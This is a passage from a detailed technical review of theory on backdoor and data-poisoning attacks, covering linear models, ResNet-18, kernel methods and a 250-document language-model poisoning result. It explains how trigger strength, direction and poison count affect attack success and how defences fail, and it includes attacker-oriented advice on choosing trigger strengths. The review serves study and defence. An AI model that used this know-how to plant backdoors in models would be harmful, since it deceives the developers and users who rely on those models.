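With limited data, the learned weights also contain random errors in all the other directions. These errors add a noise term to the variance. The term doesn't grow with w · μ, so it matters less when w · μ is larger. Suppose the noise is a fifth of the variance when α = 0, and that without noise the accuracy would be 95.8%, as in the two-dimensional example. If the noise stays constant while w · μ rises from 0.450 to its limit of 0.487, clean accuracy rises from 93.9% to 94.2%.

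A fifth is a realistic share of the variance for noise. Flynn and colleagues used the averages and covariance of airplane and automobile pictures from CIFAR-10 to calculate the shares for logistic regression. Noise makes up 19.67% of the variance, the class difference 79.93%, and the trigger less than half a percent. (The paper gives π = 5% in one place and 10% in another for this calculation.) Theories that assume unlimited data leave out the noise, and with it this reason for clean accuracy to improve.

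The effect helps the attacker because a customer who tests the model sees a smaller loss of accuracy. But past the peak, the backdoor also becomes weaker.

### The same curves in ResNet-18

Flynn and colleagues then looked for these effects in trained models. They used the airplane and automobile pictures from CIFAR-10, added a 2 × 2 patch to the top-left corner of about a tenth of the airplanes (5% of the training set), and labelled these as automobiles. They varied the training strength from 0 to 1.5 and kept the test strength at 0.5. A strength of 0.5 changes each of the patch's 12 colour values by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

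With logistic regression, clean accuracy rose steadily as the trigger used in training got stronger, while the attack's success rate rose to a peak and then fell. Gaussian data with the same averages and covariance as the real pictures gave closely matching curves, and so did the theory. Gaussian data is therefore a reasonable stand-in for real pictures for a linear classifier.

Averaged over 25 runs, ResNet-18 showed the same rise in clean accuracy and the same peak in the success rate, although it is not linear and so the proofs don't apply to it. The researchers also tested 20 different axes of the data as trigger directions, this time with a strength of 0.5 in both training and testing. The attack worked best along axes with low variance.

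These runs show that a stronger training trigger can weaken an attack on a deep network, but they don't establish that the cause is the same as in a linear classifier. A linear classifier responds to any trigger in proportion to its strength. A deep network trained with much brighter triggers could instead learn to react only to patches above a certain brightness. A test trigger of 0.5 would then be too dim to work, which would produce a similar peak. The runs also cover only one network, one pair of classes and one poison fraction.

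### Whether the test trigger changes too

The two theories don't contradict each other, because "a stronger trigger" means something different in each. Wang and colleagues use the same trigger for training and testing, so it gets stronger in both, while Flynn and colleagues strengthen only the training trigger.

The worked case shows both results. The table lists the average score of source inputs that contain the trigger. The model gives an input the target label if its score is above zero.

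| Training strength | Score if the test strength is always 4 | Score if the test strength equals the training strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.18 | −0.38 |
| 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 20 | −0.20 | 0.93 |

In the last column, the imprint still shrinks between 4.5 and 20, but the test trigger grows faster than the imprint shrinks, so the score keeps rising. It levels off at 1, the target label's value under squared loss.

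*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) derives both curves from a single model, ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The data form one round cloud with labels assigned at random, half to each class, so a model without a backdoor gives the target label to half of all triggered inputs. When the penalty is very small, the imprint is proportional to πα/(1 + πα²), which peaks at a trigger strength of α = 1/√π. If the test trigger has the same strength as the training trigger, the average output is proportional to πα²/(1 + πα²), which never falls as α grows. With π = 5%, the output reaches half of its ceiling at a strength of 4.5 and 95% at a strength of 20. The 2026 paper extended this work to classes that differ, to clouds of any shape and to other losses.

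Granziol and Flynn also found that a larger regularisation penalty lowers the imprint. For realistic settings, though, it tended to raise the attack's success rate, presumably because it also reduces the noise in the other weights. They saw the same tendency on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues, by contrast, had generally found that stronger regularisation protects a model, so the penalty isn't a dependable defence.

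If the attacker has already poisoned the data and can change only the test trigger, the score in the linear theory rises in proportion to that trigger's strength, without a peak. Chen and colleagues relied on this when they trained with faint patterns and tested with stronger ones. Qi and colleagues also used different triggers in training and testing, to keep the success rate high while making poisoned examples harder to tell from clean ones inside the network.

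An attacker should therefore make the test trigger as strong as circumstances allow, and choose the training strength separately. In the worked example, the best training strength is about 4.5, whether the sticker on the stop sign has a strength of 3 or 6.

### What each theory assumes

Both theories predict that triggers work best along low-variance directions and that a stronger training trigger does less harm to clean accuracy. Their agreement is more convincing because they make very different assumptions about the learner.

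Wang and colleagues allow a flexible learner, but they assume it learns the poisoned data as efficiently as clean data. That assumption is plausible for kernel methods with a lot of data, but much harder to verify for a particular neural network. They also hold π fixed as n grows, and leave open what happens if π shrinks towards zero. Their theorems cover two-class problems where the poisoned examples have false labels. They outline how to extend the method to more classes and to clean-label attacks, but don't work out the bounds.

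Flynn and colleagues calculate what the model learns, so they don't need such an assumption about how well it does. But they do require a linear classifier, Gaussian classes with the same covariance, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes. The last condition is usually easy to meet when the data has many dimensions, because two random directions in, for example, 3,072 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. It would fail if an attacker built the trigger from features of the target class. Their proof that the lowest-variance direction is best covers only squared loss, and the evidence for logistic regression and ResNet-18 is experimental.

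## What does theory say about how few poisoned examples are enough?

The two theories of trigger strength hold the poison fraction π fixed as the training set grows, so the number of poisoned examples grows too. A real attacker may have 250 poisoned documents and no way to add more when the developer collects more clean text. The smallest fraction that is enough and the smallest number that is enough are therefore separate questions, since one poisoned example is 1% of a training set of 100 but a millionth of a percent of a training set of 100 million.

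### What the best defence can survive

The most general results concern the fraction of training examples that are poisoned, and they apply to the best possible learner, not to ordinary training. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs k clean examples to classify a given input correctly, no learner can reliably classify that input once an attacker has changed about n/k of the n training examples, up to a constant factor. If a task takes 500 clean examples, the limit for a training set of 50,000 is around 100. They assume the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both add and remove examples.

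For example, two possible data distributions might differ on only 1% of examples but call for different labels on some input. A learner needs about 100 examples to have a fair chance of seeing any difference. An attacker who rewrites the right 1% of the data can make one distribution look exactly like the other, so nobody can tell which label is correct. Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for a few simple tasks, including one with round Gaussian classes, but not in general.

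A known defence comes within a constant factor of this limit. The learner splits the 50,000 examples into 100 groups of 500, trains a separate model on each group, and lets the models vote. One poisoned example can affect only one vote, so if all 100 models would have been right on an input, the attacker has to corrupt about 50 of them. The conjecture also implies that this defence gets stronger when models need fewer examples to learn, because the learner can then form more groups. Using altered copies of the training pictures to improve the models' data efficiency doubled the number of poisoned examples the defence could provably withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a collection of traffic signs.

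Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues proved a related limit on the error rate in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022). Their attacker sees a test input before replacing a share π of the training data to get that input misclassified. If some classifier in the family is perfect on clean data, the best learner's worst-case error is proportional to π times the VC dimension. Linear classifiers on pictures of 28 × 28 pixels have a VC dimension of 785, so replacing 0.01% of the data allows an error on the order of 8%. The attacker can do more when no classifier in the family is perfect. For any learner that doesn't use randomness, there is a task on which the attack makes the learner's error at least twice that of the best classifier. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) returns to that case.

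Hanneke and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that the best learner's error shrinks to zero if π does so as the training set grows, which happens when the number of poisoned examples is fixed. This guarantee covers test inputs from the clean distribution. A backdoor attacker uses triggered inputs, which may never occur in that distribution, so a learner could get every one of them wrong and still satisfy the guarantee. The proof therefore does not contradict the experiments with 250 documents.

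The developers in those experiments also trained a single model in the usual way. Splitting the data among several models and combining their outputs by vote would stop most backdoors made with one poisoned example, since only one of the models would train on it. For language models, this defence would make each model less capable, because it would learn from only a small part of the text.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the Lethal Dose Conjecture overestimates the effect of attacks on overall accuracy, because the poisoned examples that spoil one test input may do nothing to another. A backdoor attacker largely avoids this problem, since the same poisoned examples can work for every input with the trigger.

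### One poisoned example

In ordinary training, one poisoned example can be enough. Earlier proofs of this assumed that the attacker knows all of the clean data. Wang, Kundu and colleagues' upper bound on the loss for triggered inputs is little help here, because it grows by a factor of n when only one of n training examples is poisoned (π = 1/n).

Peinemann and colleagues proved that one poisoned example is enough to backdoor a linear classifier. The attacker needs to know only the number of training examples n, an upper limit R on their length, the learning algorithm and its settings, and a limit B on the size of the model's scores. The attacker picks a random direction v and adds one training example, αv, with the target label. This example consists only of the trigger. At test time, the attacker adds the same trigger to an input at B times the strength, Bαv.

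The proof relies on the fact that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given training example. Let τ be an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between v and every clean example, ignoring its sign. The learner minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses),

where an example's hinge loss is zero if its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and rises steadily as the score gets worse. A larger C means weaker regularisation.

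Suppose the learner has finished but the poisoned example still has a score below 1. Consider what happens if the weights w move slightly in the direction of that example:

- The poisoned example's loss falls at a rate of Cα².
- The losses of the clean examples rise at a rate of at most CnτRα in total.
- The penalty on the weights rises at a rate below 1.

If Cα² is larger than CnτRα + 1, the move reduces the total, so the learner can't have been at the minimum. At the minimum, the poisoned example therefore has a score of at least 1. Adding B times this example to an input raises the input's score by at least B. No clean input scores below −B, so every triggered input scores at least zero and gets the target label. The attack can fail only if v happens to lie too close to some clean example, and the attacker can make that as unlikely as necessary by allowing for a larger τ.

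The drawback is that the poisoned example has to be slightly longer than nτR. For 50,000 pictures with 3,072 colour values each, a 95% chance of success requires a τ of about 0.09. The poisoned example then has to be about 4,400 times as long as R, and anyone who sorted the training data by length would find it immediately. Peinemann and colleagues wanted to establish that the attack is mathematically possible, and they state that they did not study whether a defender could detect it.

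The required length is much smaller if the attacker knows a direction that clean data don't use. The clean examples then contribute nothing, and the condition becomes α > 1/√C, whatever the size of the training set. The poisoned linear model also makes the same prediction as a clean model on every clean input. In a test with an added coordinate that was zero in all the clean data, the two models' predictions on 100 test inputs agreed to two decimal places.

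That condition does not include n because the formula above sums the losses of the examples. Many learners instead average the losses and keep a fixed penalty λ, which is equivalent to setting C = 1/(λn). The required strength then becomes √(λn), which grows with the size of the training set even in an unused direction.

The same idea works for regression, where the model outputs a number and the attacker wants a particular value. The attacker must then adjust the trigger for each input, which requires access to the poisoned model's predictions.

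### From linear models to ReLU networks

Peinemann and colleagues extended the proof to networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. They followed the network's output on the poisoned example during training. Each training example changes that output by an amount that depends on the network's error on that training example and on how similar the network's internal features are for the two examples. The poisoned example's own effect grows with the square of its length, while the effect of the clean examples grows only in proportion to that length, so a long enough poisoned example outweighs all the clean ones.

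To make this precise, the researchers had to show that two inputs at a wide angle to each other don't become too similar inside the network. They showed this for very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. This assumption about the weights describes the lazy regime, where the researchers consider their result most relevant. Even under these conditions, a random direction loses some of its advantage. According to their formula, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of about 0.32 after a single layer, so the clean examples interfere more and the poisoned one has to be longer.

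The theorem covers only strong triggers because of how the backdoor is activated. These networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. If the trigger is strong enough, a triggered picture is almost a scaled-up copy of the poisoned example, with the original picture as slight noise, so the network gives it the target label. A small sticker on a stop sign changes the picture far less than this argument requires.

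In experiments, much shorter examples worked. The researchers used seven datasets with 1,000 to about 50,000 training examples, including spam, phishing websites, digits and CIFAR-10. They attacked linear models and networks with three or five hidden layers. One poisoned example was enough to make the models assign the target label to every test input with the trigger, and accuracy on clean inputs fell only modestly, if at all.

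On the spam data and CIFAR-10, the poisoned example, measured as a vector, was no longer than the longest clean one. It would still look strange to a person, since a picture made from a random direction is coloured noise. The trigger was harder to hide because, on CIFAR-10, it was about four times as long as the longest clean picture. Two pictures within that clean length can differ by at most twice that length, so adding the trigger to a clean picture always makes it longer than any clean one.

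### The budget curve

An attacker who has more than one example can use a weaker trigger. Seddik and Seddik worked out this trade-off for the two Gaussian classes described earlier, with squared loss, unlimited data and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes. Their π is the share of the source class that is poisoned, so the poisoned examples make up π/2 of the training set.

Their results depend on two properties of the data, S and T. S is the distance from each class centre to the best boundary, in standard deviations. With S = 1.5, the best clean classifier is right 93.3% of the time. T is the length of a trigger of strength 1, also in standard deviations, so along an axis with variance s², T is 1/s.

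Let the target label be 1 and the source label −1. A clean classifier gives the average source input a score of −S²/(1 + S²), which is −0.69 here. The poisoned examples start from the same score, but the attacker has labelled them 1, which leaves a gap of 1.69 between score and label. For the attack to succeed 90% of the time, training has to close about 76% of this gap. Some triggered inputs need a larger increase in score than others because the data are noisy.

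A linear model can close the gap only by giving weight to an input's position along the trigger. Least squares sets this weight to the covariance between position and gap, divided by the variance of position. In units of standard deviations, the clean data have a variance of 1, and the trigger moves the poisoned examples by A = αT. They therefore add (π/2)A to the covariance, for each unit of the gap, and (π/2)A² to the variance. The weight has its effect on a triggered input at position A, so another factor of A comes in. When π is small, the share of the gap that training closes is

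(π/2)A² / (1 + (π/2)A²) = πα²T² / (2 + πα²T²).

For a given T, only the product πα² matters, so the required strength α scales as π^(−1/2). If π falls by a factor of 100, α has to rise by a factor of 10. Flynn and colleagues, also using a linear model, found the same scaling for the best training strength.

The feature-learning model adds one squaring unit, like the extra feature in the two-dimensional example, with its direction u along the trigger. (When the clean data are correlated, the best u tilts away from the trigger to avoid noise.) In clean data the squared position has a variance of 2, and in the poisoned examples its average is higher by A². The same calculation now gives

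(π/2)A⁴ / (2 + (π/2)A⁴) = πα⁴T⁴ / (4 + πα⁴T⁴).

The product that matters is πα⁴, so the required strength α scales as π^(−1/4). Cutting π by a factor of 100 raises the required α by a factor of only 3.2. Without poison, the squaring unit has no weight because the classes differ only in their average position. Poisoned examples give it weight, and it becomes a trigger detector. Because it squares the position, it should respond about equally well whether the trigger is added or subtracted.

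With S = 1.5 and T = 1, the two formulas require these trigger strengths for a 90% success rate:

| Poison fraction of the source class | Without feature learning | With feature learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.1% | 79.3 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 | 13.3 |

These are limits for very small π, and at π = 1% they understate the strength the feature learner needs. Seddik and Seddik also give an exact formula, by which a strength of 6.0 at π = 1% succeeds only about 80% of the time, and 90% success takes a strength of about 7.7. The ratio is then 3.3 instead of 4.2. At π = 0.01%, the approximation is much better, and a strength of 18.8 succeeds about 89% of the time.

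Neither model can reach 100%, because training with squared loss moves the average triggered score only to about 1, however strong the trigger is, and the noise in the other direction leaves some inputs on the wrong side. When S = 1.5 and π is small, the ceiling is 98.5%.

The attack hardly affects clean accuracy. It makes the model slightly more likely to predict the target label, so the source class loses accuracy and the target class gains almost the same amount. At π = 1%, each change is about 0.28 percentage points.

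### Does training find the trigger?

The calculation assumes that u already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. Seddik and Seddik tested this assumption by training all the weights together, with π = 10%. The learned direction had 95% of the largest possible overlap with the trigger at a strength of 4, and 64% at a strength of 16. In both cases the success rate was within three percentage points of the best achievable.

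The squaring unit becomes the easier route for the attacker once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, which is 32% at π = 1% and 10% at π = 0.01%. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 2%, so a single unit frozen at its random starting direction would be nearly useless as a detector.

But networks in the lazy regime have many frozen units rather than one. Given enough data, a model with a fixed list of all the squares and pairwise products of 3,072 pixel values (about 4.7 million terms) could build the same detector without learning any features. Kernel smoothing, which also learns no features, can recognise a cluster of poisoned examples by its position. The π^(−1/2) law is therefore well established for linear models, but less so for lazy training in general.

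Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that a trigger can be weaker along a direction in which the data vary little. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, and T is largest where the data vary least. With π = 1% and no feature learning, the required strength of 25.1 falls to 17.7 along an axis with a variance of 1/2 and rises to 43.4 along one with a variance of 3. In the text, they write the opposite, but the formula agrees with Wang, Kundu and colleagues and with Flynn and colleagues, so the statement is probably a slip. It affected the experiments, though, because the researchers say they simulated a stealthy attacker by using the direction of greatest variance, which by their own formula requires the strongest trigger.

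### Tests on four datasets

The researchers tested the two laws on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. For the picture datasets, they measured the average and covariance of each pair and trained the models on 10,000 points drawn from Gaussian classes with those properties, instead of the pictures themselves. For values of π between 1% and 36%, they searched for the trigger strength that gave a success rate of 60% or 90%. They report exponents close to −1/4 with the squaring unit and −1/2 without it on all four datasets.

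They also list success rates at fixed strengths. These are the results for π = 1% and α = 3:

| Dataset | Success rate with feature learning | Success rate without | Clean accuracy with | Clean accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30% | 14% | 93% | 93% |
| MNIST, 3 and 8 | 99% | 28% | 97% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover and coat | 99% | 10% | 97% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, ship and bird | 97% | 28% | 72% | 66% |

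Feature learning helped the attacker on every dataset, but the results on the image datasets don't fit the theory well. If two Gaussian classes have the same covariance, the best clean classifier is linear, so a squaring unit shouldn't improve clean accuracy. But on MNIST, clean accuracy was 12 points higher with feature learning. Either the models with and without feature learning must have differed in some other way, or the data weren't as described.

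The theory also underestimates the size of the effect. At α = 1, the attack on MNIST succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. The results for the linear model imply that T was about 2, and for that value the theory predicts a success rate of at most about a quarter for the feature learner. The fitted exponents are better evidence for the theory than the success rates, though they come from poison fractions of 1% and above.

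Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network in both regimes. With feature learning, a weaker trigger was enough at every poison fraction they tried. This is evidence that the effect has the same direction in a less artificial model.

### Do any of these theories predict 250 documents?

In the gibberish experiment of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents remained enough as the clean text grew 20-fold. The theories give different answers to what an attacker should need in that case:

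| Source | Effect of 20 times more clean data |
|---|---|
| Wang, Levine and Feizi | The best defence can survive up to about 20 times as many poisoned examples |
| Manoj and Blum | No change, but a larger model may need more poisoned examples |
| Peinemann and colleagues, random direction | Still one example, but the proof requires it to be over 20 times as long |
| Seddik and Seddik, without feature learning | The same number of examples, but a trigger 4.5 times as strong |
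| Seddik and Seddik, with feature learning | The same number of examples, but a trigger 2.1 times as strong |
| Souly and colleagues, experiments | The same 250 documents with the same trigger |

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a theoretical counterpart of the experimental finding. Feature learning does reduce how much stronger the trigger must be to offset a smaller poison fraction, from a factor of 4.5 to 2.1. But the trigger must still get stronger, and the attacker in the experiments couldn't strengthen it because it was a fixed string of text. If α stays the same, both formulas require the same π as before, so the attacker would need 20 times as many poisoned documents, with or without feature learning.

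The dependence on π arises because clean data varies along the trigger. A string that never occurs in clean text is closer to an unused direction, for which T becomes infinite and the formulas no longer set a minimum for α or π. An unused direction is therefore the more promising explanation of why a constant number of poisoned examples is enough. Manoj and Blum had already proved that in such a case the number doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

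The number the theorem gives is far too high, however. The calculation that gave 220 million poisoned pictures for ResNet-18 gives about 260 billion poisoned documents for the largest language model and less than a twentieth of that for the smallest. In the experiments, the threshold can't have risen by more than a factor of 2.5 between those two models. The theorem gives a number that is enough, not the smallest one that works, so the experiments don't refute it, but it doesn't explain the number they found.

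Peinemann and colleagues' result, by contrast, gives too low a number for language models. They show that one strong enough example can backdoor a linear model trained on the sum of its losses if the trigger lies in a direction the clean data doesn't use, whereas 100 documents were too few for the language models. An attacker can't make a string of text arbitrarily strong in the theorem's sense, and producing gibberish is more complicated than choosing one of two labels.

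A likely reason for both mismatches is that these theories describe a learner that finds the best fit to the whole training set or trains on all of it at once. A language model typically trains on each document once or a few times and updates its weights after each batch. In the simplest version of Souly and colleagues' guess about updates, each poisoned document moves the relevant weights by a fixed amount, and clean text does not move them. The total movement then depends only on the number of poisoned documents.

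This simple version is at best roughly right. If each document's effect were proportional to the learning rate, a learning rate 16 times lower would require 16 times as many poisoned examples, but GPT-3.5 Turbo needed only 4.5 times as many. Training on clean text also weakens the backdoor. In one of the Pythia experiments, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of further clean training. Such a slow decline could make the required number of poisoned documents rise with the size of the training set, but by too little to show in experiments that tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents.

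## Do the explanations hold for deep networks?

The formulas for trigger strength and poison fraction come mostly from models with one or two layers and data drawn from Gaussian distributions. By contrast, ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, takes photographs as input, and changes its features as it trains. Nobody can yet derive the weights that such a network will learn. Researchers have instead simplified the network enough to analyze its training, proved bounds that hold for any network under extra conditions, or looked inside trained networks for the patterns that the simple models predict.

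### Very wide networks

An extremely wide network trains in the lazy regime, because each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data. For an input x, let φ(x) list the rate at which the network's output on x changes with each weight. The **neural tangent kernel** of two inputs is φ(x) · φ(x′), and it determines how much a training step on x changes the output on x′. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays fixed during training, and training with squared loss has an exact solution.

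Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, used this to calculate the effect of poisoned pictures without training on them, and then searched for the most effective ones. For one poisoned example p and one triggered test input a, the prediction on a changes by

[r(p) · r(a)] / [r(p) · r(p)] × (target label − clean model's prediction on p),

where r(x) is the part of φ(x) that is perpendicular to the features of all the clean training examples. This is close to Manoj and Blum's unused direction, but among the network's features instead of the pixels.

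As r(p) gets shorter, the denominator shrinks faster than the numerator, so a fainter training trigger has a larger effect. Suppose the target label is 1, the clean model predicts −1 for both inputs, r(a) has length 1, and the cosine of the angle between r(p) and r(a) is 0.2. If r(p) has length 1, the prediction on a rises only to −0.6. If r(p) has length 0.25, it rises to 0.6 and the attack succeeds. This happens because the model has to fit the poisoned picture exactly, so if a clean picture with the opposite label lies very close to it, the prediction must change steeply between the two. A full-strength trigger moves an input much further in the same direction, which changes the prediction more.

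Flynn and colleagues predicted that the best trigger strength for training rises as the poison fraction falls. Hayase and Oh found the reverse in the poisoned images they computed, where the trigger got fainter when there were fewer images. The two theories assume different learners. The linear classifier that Flynn and colleagues analyzed has a penalty on large weights, so a few poisoned examples close to the clean data mostly don't affect it, but they do affect Hayase and Oh's kernel model because it fits every example.

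The researchers tested their explanations on WideResNet, a deep image network, which they trained to tell trucks from deer. The trigger was a pattern of faint vertical stripes. A clean network gave this pattern the target label 5.5% of the time.

| Poisoned pictures | Success with randomly chosen pictures | Success with computed pictures | Kernel's forecast for computed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
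| 1 | 5.9% | 11.0% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 35.2% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 72.1% | 95.2% |
| 30 | 49.6% | 90.7% | 96.4% |

With randomly chosen pictures, it took 300 examples to reach 89.3%, so the method cut the number needed roughly tenfold. But the forecast for a single picture was badly wrong. The search also changed more than the trigger's strength, so the results don't show that fainter training triggers caused the improvement.

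The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of kernel. The results in the table come from a kernel that the researchers computed after training the network on clean data, when its features had formed. Ten pictures designed with the infinite-width kernel succeeded only 23.1% of the time, hardly better than random ones. With a kernel computed from the network's random starting weights, the rate was 11.3%. The infinite-width kernel, which is the version of the theory that mathematicians can solve exactly, was therefore of little use for designing attacks on this network.

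The infinite-width kernel transferred poorly to a real network, which weakens the paper's explanation of why neural networks are so vulnerable. Hayase and Oh conjecture that deep networks are vulnerable because distant examples keep their influence. Their argument compares the infinite-width kernel with the Laplace kernel, in which an example's influence fades with distance. In a small three-dimensional dataset, one poisoned point changed the labels of all the triggered points under the infinite-width kernel, but the label of only one under the Laplace kernel.

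### A race between the trigger and the picture

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) follows the training of a network whose features do change. The network has two layers, and only the first is trained. Each picture consists of separate patches. One patch contains one of K useful features, such as an ear or a wheel, and the others contain noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with the trigger and changes the label.

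The first layer responds very weakly to any pattern at the start, and its response to a pattern grows in proportion to the square of its current size. Growth is therefore slow for a long time and then sudden. If a pattern has length ℓ and appears in a share s of the training pictures, the network needs a time of roughly 1/(sℓ³) to learn it, leaving out factors that are the same for every pattern. Each useful feature has length 1 and appears in a share 1/K of the pictures. The trigger has length α and appears in a share π, so the network learns it first if

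πKα³ > 1.

With π = 1% and K = 10, α has to exceed about 2.2. With K = 100, the threshold falls to 1, because each useful feature is rarer and takes longer to learn. The formal theorem requires the stricter condition that πKα² be much larger than 1. Under that condition, the trained network classifies clean pictures correctly and gives triggered ones the target label, with high probability. The poisoned examples hardly affect how long the network takes to learn the useful features.

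The theorem also requires patches with a very large number of coordinates. Taken literally, its condition requires far more than 900 billion coordinates per patch for 6,000 pictures with four patches each and K = 10, whereas a whole MNIST picture has 784.

The order of learning is easier to check. Li and Liu trained ResNet-18 on airplanes and birds from CIFAR-10, with a plain patch on 5% of the pictures. The loss fell faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones in the first five passes through the data. This agrees with most of Wu and colleagues' results, although they also found cases where a network learned the plain patch more slowly.

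Li and Liu also varied the size of the training set and found that larger sets needed a smaller poison fraction, which they took as support for their theory. The pattern looks different when the fractions are converted to numbers of poisoned examples. The table lists the smallest amount of poison they tried that gave a success rate above 95%.

| Training pictures | MNIST, zeros and fives | CIFAR-10, airplanes and birds |
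|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | more than 200 | 80 (4%) |
| 4,000 | 160 (4%) | 120 (3%) |
| 6,000 | 180 (3%) | 180 (3%) |
| 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 160 (2%) |
| 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) |

The number of poisoned pictures shows no clear trend, much as in Souly and colleagues' language models. The theorem's condition depends on the fraction of pictures that are poisoned, so with the same trigger and the same K, it would require five times as many poisoned pictures in a set five times as large. The condition is only sufficient, so the results don't contradict it, but it doesn't explain them either. The networks trained on more pictures also received more updates, because the number of passes through the data stayed the same.

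Another of their experiments roughly tests Seddik and Seddik's budget curve. The corner of an MNIST picture is black, so a patch at 50% opacity has half the strength of an opaque one. With 6,000 pictures, a 95% success rate required a poison fraction of 7% at half strength and 3% or 4% at full strength, depending on the run. Doubling the strength should cut the required fraction by a factor of 4 without feature learning and 16 with it. Here it fell by a factor of about 2, and for an 85% success rate it fell from 6% to 2%. The two laws apply to smaller fractions than these, and the researchers tested only whole percentages, but the results don't suggest a factor of 16.

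### Correct labels

In a clean-label attack, only training pictures of the target class carry the trigger. A network can therefore fit the data perfectly and still classify triggered pictures of other classes correctly. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a good fit does guarantee a working backdoor.

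Their first theorem concerns clean accuracy. If the attacker poisons a share π of the target class, then with high probability

error on clean inputs ≤ (4 − 2π)/(1 − π) × (error on the poisoned training set) + a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

The proof relies on the unpoisoned examples still being random draws from the clean data. The multiplier is 4.2 for π = 10% and 6 for π = 50%. But the last term also grows with the network's width and depth. For ten classes, 50,000 examples, π = 10% and a network 512 units wide and 18 layers deep, that term is about 145 if the unknown constant is 1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about a network of that size.

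The second theorem limits how often the backdoor fails. The limit is roughly proportional to the training loss divided by π, with further terms that are small if three conditions hold:

- The trigger makes a clean network misclassify pictures of the target class.
- The trigger looks much the same on the target class as on the others.
- The trigger alone raises the poisoned network's score for the target label, compared with a clean network's, by nearly as much as the trigger on a picture does.

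The first condition is a mathematical version of Turner and colleagues' finding that these attacks work better when the poisoned pictures are hard to classify. The last condition is the most demanding. It comes close to assuming that the backdoor works on any background, and an attacker can't check it in advance because it concerns the network after poisoning. Yu and colleagues built a trigger meant to meet all three conditions by combining adversarial noise with a pattern that networks learn easily, and they report that it worked in a variety of settings. This supports using the conditions to design attacks, but other attacks may succeed without meeting them.

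### Perpendicular gradients

In 2024, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured large networks directly. Their paper, *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, compared 14 attacks and 12 defences and proposed two properties to explain why defences fail.

They treat training as two tasks, one after the other: the network learns the backdoor within a few passes through the data and then improves on clean pictures. Let θ_b be the weights after the first stage and θ_c the weights at the end. For a triggered input x, the output f at the end of training is approximately

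f(x, θ_c) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b),

where ∇f lists the output's sensitivity to each weight. If the later change in the weights is perpendicular to ∇f, the last term is zero and the backdoor survives. This property is **orthogonality**. The theorem assumes it and does not derive it from the data or the trigger.

There is good evidence that the backdoor survives clean training. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for 10 passes and then on clean data alone for 100, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The evidence for orthogonality is weaker. They measured the angle between the average gradient of the loss on clean pictures and on triggered ones, which isn't the angle in the theorem. For the plain patch it was 79° at the end of training, and they count about 70° as orthogonal. The cosine of 70° is 0.34, whereas two random directions in the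 space of 11 million weights would almost always be within a fraction of a degree of 90°. The clean and triggered gradients therefore still point partly in the same direction.

To measure the other property, **linearity**, the researchers added noise to the inputs of the neurons that respond most to triggered pictures, then scored how well a linear formula predicted the change in those neurons' outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction.

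They expected defences that remove neurons or retrain the network to work best against attacks with high orthogonality. The table shows how two such defences performed against some of the attacks. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean pictures hardly activate, and neural attention distillation (NAD) retrains the network to imitate a cleaner copy. Without a defence, each attack succeeded at least 94% of the time.

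| Attack | Angle | Linearity | Success after fine-pruning | Success after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 79° | 0.99 | 2% | 1% |
| LIRA, a learned invisible trigger | 73° | 1.00 | 60% | 100% |
| SIG, a striped pattern | 72° | 0.77 | 79% | 96% |
| WaNet, a slight warp | 65° | 0.82 | 2% | 1% |
| Instagram-style filter | 62° | 0.82 | 1% | 2% |
| Reflection, a faint mirrored image | 61° | 0.88 | 100% | 99% |
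| Composite, a mix of ordinary features | 43° | 0.68 | 91% | 94% |

The plain patch, Reflection and Composite fit the explanation, but the other four attacks don't. LIRA and SIG survived better than WaNet and the filter attack, even though their angles are larger. Linearity doesn't explain LIRA's result either, because LIRA has the highest linearity score in the table.

Zhang and colleagues provided better evidence by changing one attack at a time. They trained networks to be less confident of the target label on triggered pictures. For a patch trigger, the angle fell from 79° to 66°, while the success rate after fine-pruning rose from 4% to 14% and the rate after NAD rose from 2% to 18%. The measurements for two other triggers changed in the same directions. Orthogonality may therefore help to compare versions of the same attack, though the lower confidence could have affected the defences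 in some other way.

### Five pictures near the boundary

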